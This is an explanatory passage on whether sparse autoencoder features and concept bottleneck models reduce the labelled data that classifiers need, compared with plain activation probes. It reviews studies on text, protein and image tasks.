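When a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations as its features. Suppose a hospital wants to find the discharge notes that mention living alone. It runs 200 labelled notes through a language model and saves one layer's activations for the last token of each note, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens. It then fits a logistic regression to these activations, without changing the language model.

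*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that several kinds of probe work reliably with few positive examples. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, before the hospital fits its probe. But nobody can read the fitted probe, because it gives a weight to each of hundreds or thousands of activations, and a single activation usually responds to many unrelated things.

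### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations in a form people may be able to read. Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of unlabelled text. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of SAEs and describe the usual design. An encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of feature values z, most of which are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature:

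ĥ = b + Dz

Here b is a constant and the columns of D are the directions. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z), where Ω(z) is a penalty on active features and λ sets its strength. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, an SAE rewrites 768 activations as 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active at once. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what the texts have in common.

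Suppose one of the 6,144 features is active exactly when a note mentions living alone. A probe that uses a single feature, in either direction, has 12,288 hypotheses. With ε and δ of 0.05 and no noise, 249 examples are enough by the finite-class bound. A linear probe on the 768 activations has a VC dimension of 769, and for its hardest target it needs a number of examples at least proportional to that dimension. Favouring sparse weights on the activations themselves would not help much, because a concept is usually spread across many of them. An SAE may provide new axes on which the target is sparse, so that a probe on a few SAE features would need fewer labels.

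### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hypothesis on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and basketball players. The activations came from the language model Gemma-2-9B, and the team built each SAE probe in four steps:

1. They ran the SAE's encoder on the activations at the last token of each training text.
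2. They averaged each feature's value separately over the positive and the negative examples.
3. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference between the two averages.
4. They fitted a logistic regression with L1 regularisation to those features.

Five baseline methods used the original activations: logistic regression with L2 regularisation, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. The team tried ten settings for each.

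The scarce-data test used 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. It simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the AUC on new texts. On average, adding them made no meaningful difference at any training size. It also didn't help when one label was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression. The results were similar with a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

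Validation scores are unreliable with so few examples, and many methods tied with perfect scores on the smallest samples. But the team broke ties in favour of the SAE probes, and the original activations also did better in a direct comparison with logistic regression. This is strong evidence that the SAEs of the time did not generally reduce the number of labels needed. With 1,024 examples, probes that used more features were more accurate on almost every dataset, but a probe with 128 features would be hard to read.

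Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not only its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on some of their datasets, then let the baselines use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to weight most heavily.

| SAE probe uses | Baselines use | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
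|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of the two | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain therefore came from reading more of the text. Kantamneni and Engels recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Another study with positive results also compared its SAE classifiers with last-token baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies differ in too many other ways for the choice of baseline to explain the whole disagreement.

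A very small probe did do better on mislabelled examples in a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models rechecked 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the corrected ones. A single SAE feature, a 128-feature probe and ordinary logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but on the mislabelled sentences the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst. A one-feature probe is probably too simple to learn the labelling mistakes. Since its overall accuracy was no higher, though, it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

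### Better autoencoders and other tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released in 2023 and 2024. The newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats earlier ones on another benchmark, SAEBench, but is only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, varied the number of labels. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, so that features would reflect a passage's subject more than its exact words. They then used the SAEs to sort scientific papers into eight fields, with 1 to 256 labelled papers per field. The SAE that performed best had learned to predict the average activations of a neighbouring passage. The choice of SAE therefore affects how well papers can be sorted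 with few labels. However, the test compared SAEs only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them needs fewer labels than a probe on the original activations.

A result in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has the same problem. An SAE-based detector of toxic text kept about 99% of its performance with 10% of the labelled data, but a plain probe might have done the same.

Recent comparisons with plain activations mostly agree with the 2025 result. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) applies the same selection procedure to SAE features and to coordinates computed directly from the activations. The direct coordinates detected labels better in all 18 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.18 AUC, though these covered only nine pairs of model and task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in a research update that linear probes also beat SAEs at detecting harmful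 intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this result, their team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

The best evidence on the other side comes from biology. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, trained SAEs on the activations of ESM2, a protein language model, and used the features to predict how well protein variants work. With as few as 24 labelled sequences, the SAE features matched or beat the plain ESM2 baselines. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to the features being compact and biologically meaningful. This suggests that SAE features can reduce the number of labelled examples needed when they suit the target, though not always, since they sometimes only matched the baselines.

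### Why readable features may not help

Kantamneni and colleagues raise the possibility that even perfect features would save few labels, and suggest testing it where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does part of this test with artificial activations built from known features. Plain probes detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Current SAEs therefore recover features imperfectly even when clean ones exist. However, the probes had millions of activations to train on, so the benchmark did not test learning from few examples.

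One reason is that the SAE may have no feature for the needed concept. An SAE can't reliably learn a concept that rarely appears in its training text, so one trained on web pages might have no feature for a rare surgical complication. A feature can also be narrower than its name. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for mentions of living rooms that had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

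The SAE may also split a concept over several features. Suppose eight features each cover a different way of saying that a patient lives alone, all equally common, and each note activates only one of them. With ten positive training notes, there is a 26% chance that a given feature never appears, so the probe will miss about a quarter of new positive notes. It needs 35 positive notes to bring the miss rate below 1%. A plain probe could avoid the problem if all eight phrases shift the activations in a common direction. Similarly, in the grandparent example, a learner without "parent" had to learn four separate rules.

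Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a "diabetes" feature might stay inactive on notes that mention insulin because an "insulin" feature already carries the information. Someone who relied on the "diabetes" feature to find patients with diabetes would miss those patients.

Finally, the SAE never reconstructs the activations exactly, so a probe on its features loses some information that a probe on the raw activations can still use. This loss adds to the approximation error, which doesn't shrink with more labels, unlike the estimation error that feature splitting mostly adds.

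Plain probes may also need fewer labels than the theoretical bounds imply. The bounds for rotation-invariant learners, such as logistic regression with L2 regularisation, assume that inputs vary equally in every direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the concept lies along one of the main directions, the probe can learn it from few examples, just as the regression picked out the useful feature among a million tiny irrelevant ones.

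Because the features have names, one possible remedy is to discard those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of the three tasks they tried, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from altering the texts.

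### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers can also choose features themselves and train the network to produce them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this method to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

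Each model was trained on random subsets of the data. For the X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about 25% of the data was as accurate as a standard network trained on all of it. The gain was small for the birds, where the best bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the standard network when trained on small samples but less accurate when trained on the full dataset.

The standard network had learned from 21,340 X-rays with one grade each, so a quarter of the data is 5,335 X-rays. But each X-ray for the bottleneck model also had ten concept labels:

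| | X-rays | Labels per X-ray | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 21,340 | 1 | 21,340 |
| Bottleneck model | 5,335 | 11 | 58,685 |

The bottleneck model needed a quarter of the X-rays but nearly three times as many labels. Radiologists made fewer judgements than there were labels, because they assessed most concepts only in patients with signs of arthritis and the researchers filled in zeros for the rest. Koh and colleagues note that concept labels can be cheap if a doctor is already looking at the image. If a new X-ray with its grade costs 1 unit, the bottleneck model is cheaper as long as each concept label costs less than 0.3 units.

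The experiment therefore doesn't show that readability saves examples, since the standard network never saw the concept labels. A fairer comparison is with a network that learns to predict the concepts as an extra task but doesn't have to base its answer on them. Koh and colleagues trained one on the full data:

| | Error on X-ray grades (0 to 3 scale) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
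| Best bottleneck model | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The network with the extra task was nearly as accurate as the bottleneck model on X-rays and more accurate on birds. So most of the benefit on the full X-ray data seems to come from the extra labels. Koh and colleagues report learning curves only for the bottleneck and standard models, so it is unclear whether the extra task would have reduced the number of X-rays needed for training by as much.

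### When concept labels save examples

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which every relationship is linear and the label depends on the input only through the concepts. Let d be the number of input features, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the label. For large n, the excess squared error is about

d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n

for the standard model, and at most about

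(dσ_C² + kσ_Y²)/n

for the bottleneck model. The standard model has to estimate d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. With concept labels, the noise in the final label affects only the k weights that link the concepts to it.

Suppose d = 100, k = 5, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1. The error is then 110/n without the bottleneck and 15/n with it, so the bottleneck model needs about a seventh as many examples. If the two variances are swapped, so that most of the noise is in the concepts, the errors are 110/n and 100.5/n, and the saving almost disappears. The analysis uses one sample of size n to learn the concepts and another to learn the label from them, so counting both samples halves the saving. The formula doesn't depend on whether the concepts have names, so five unnamed laboratory measurements with the same noise would help just as much.

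Concepts that are hard to learn can also reduce accuracy. The X-ray data originally included 18 concepts, but eight were too rare for the network to predict accurately, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate. A standard network also doesn't necessarily contain the concepts that doctors use. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to find the ten remaining concepts in the standard network, the average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck model.

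*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a newer design that, trained on 10% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, matches an older bottleneck model trained on all of them. Both models predict through named concepts, so the tenfold reduction in training data comes from a better way of measuring the concepts, not from readability.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) adds a direct route from the image to the label, so the model can use information the concepts leave out. On artificial images, these hybrids were generally more accurate than a standard network when the concepts were informative, and no worse when the concepts were useless. However, people can read only part of how a hybrid reaches its answer.

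The same work also tested models whose predicted concepts had to be a plain yes or no. This restriction substantially reduced the accuracy of the pure bottleneck model on birds but hardly affected the hybrids. The pure bottleneck model had apparently relied on the exact values of its concept scores, which carry more information than whether the named concept is present.
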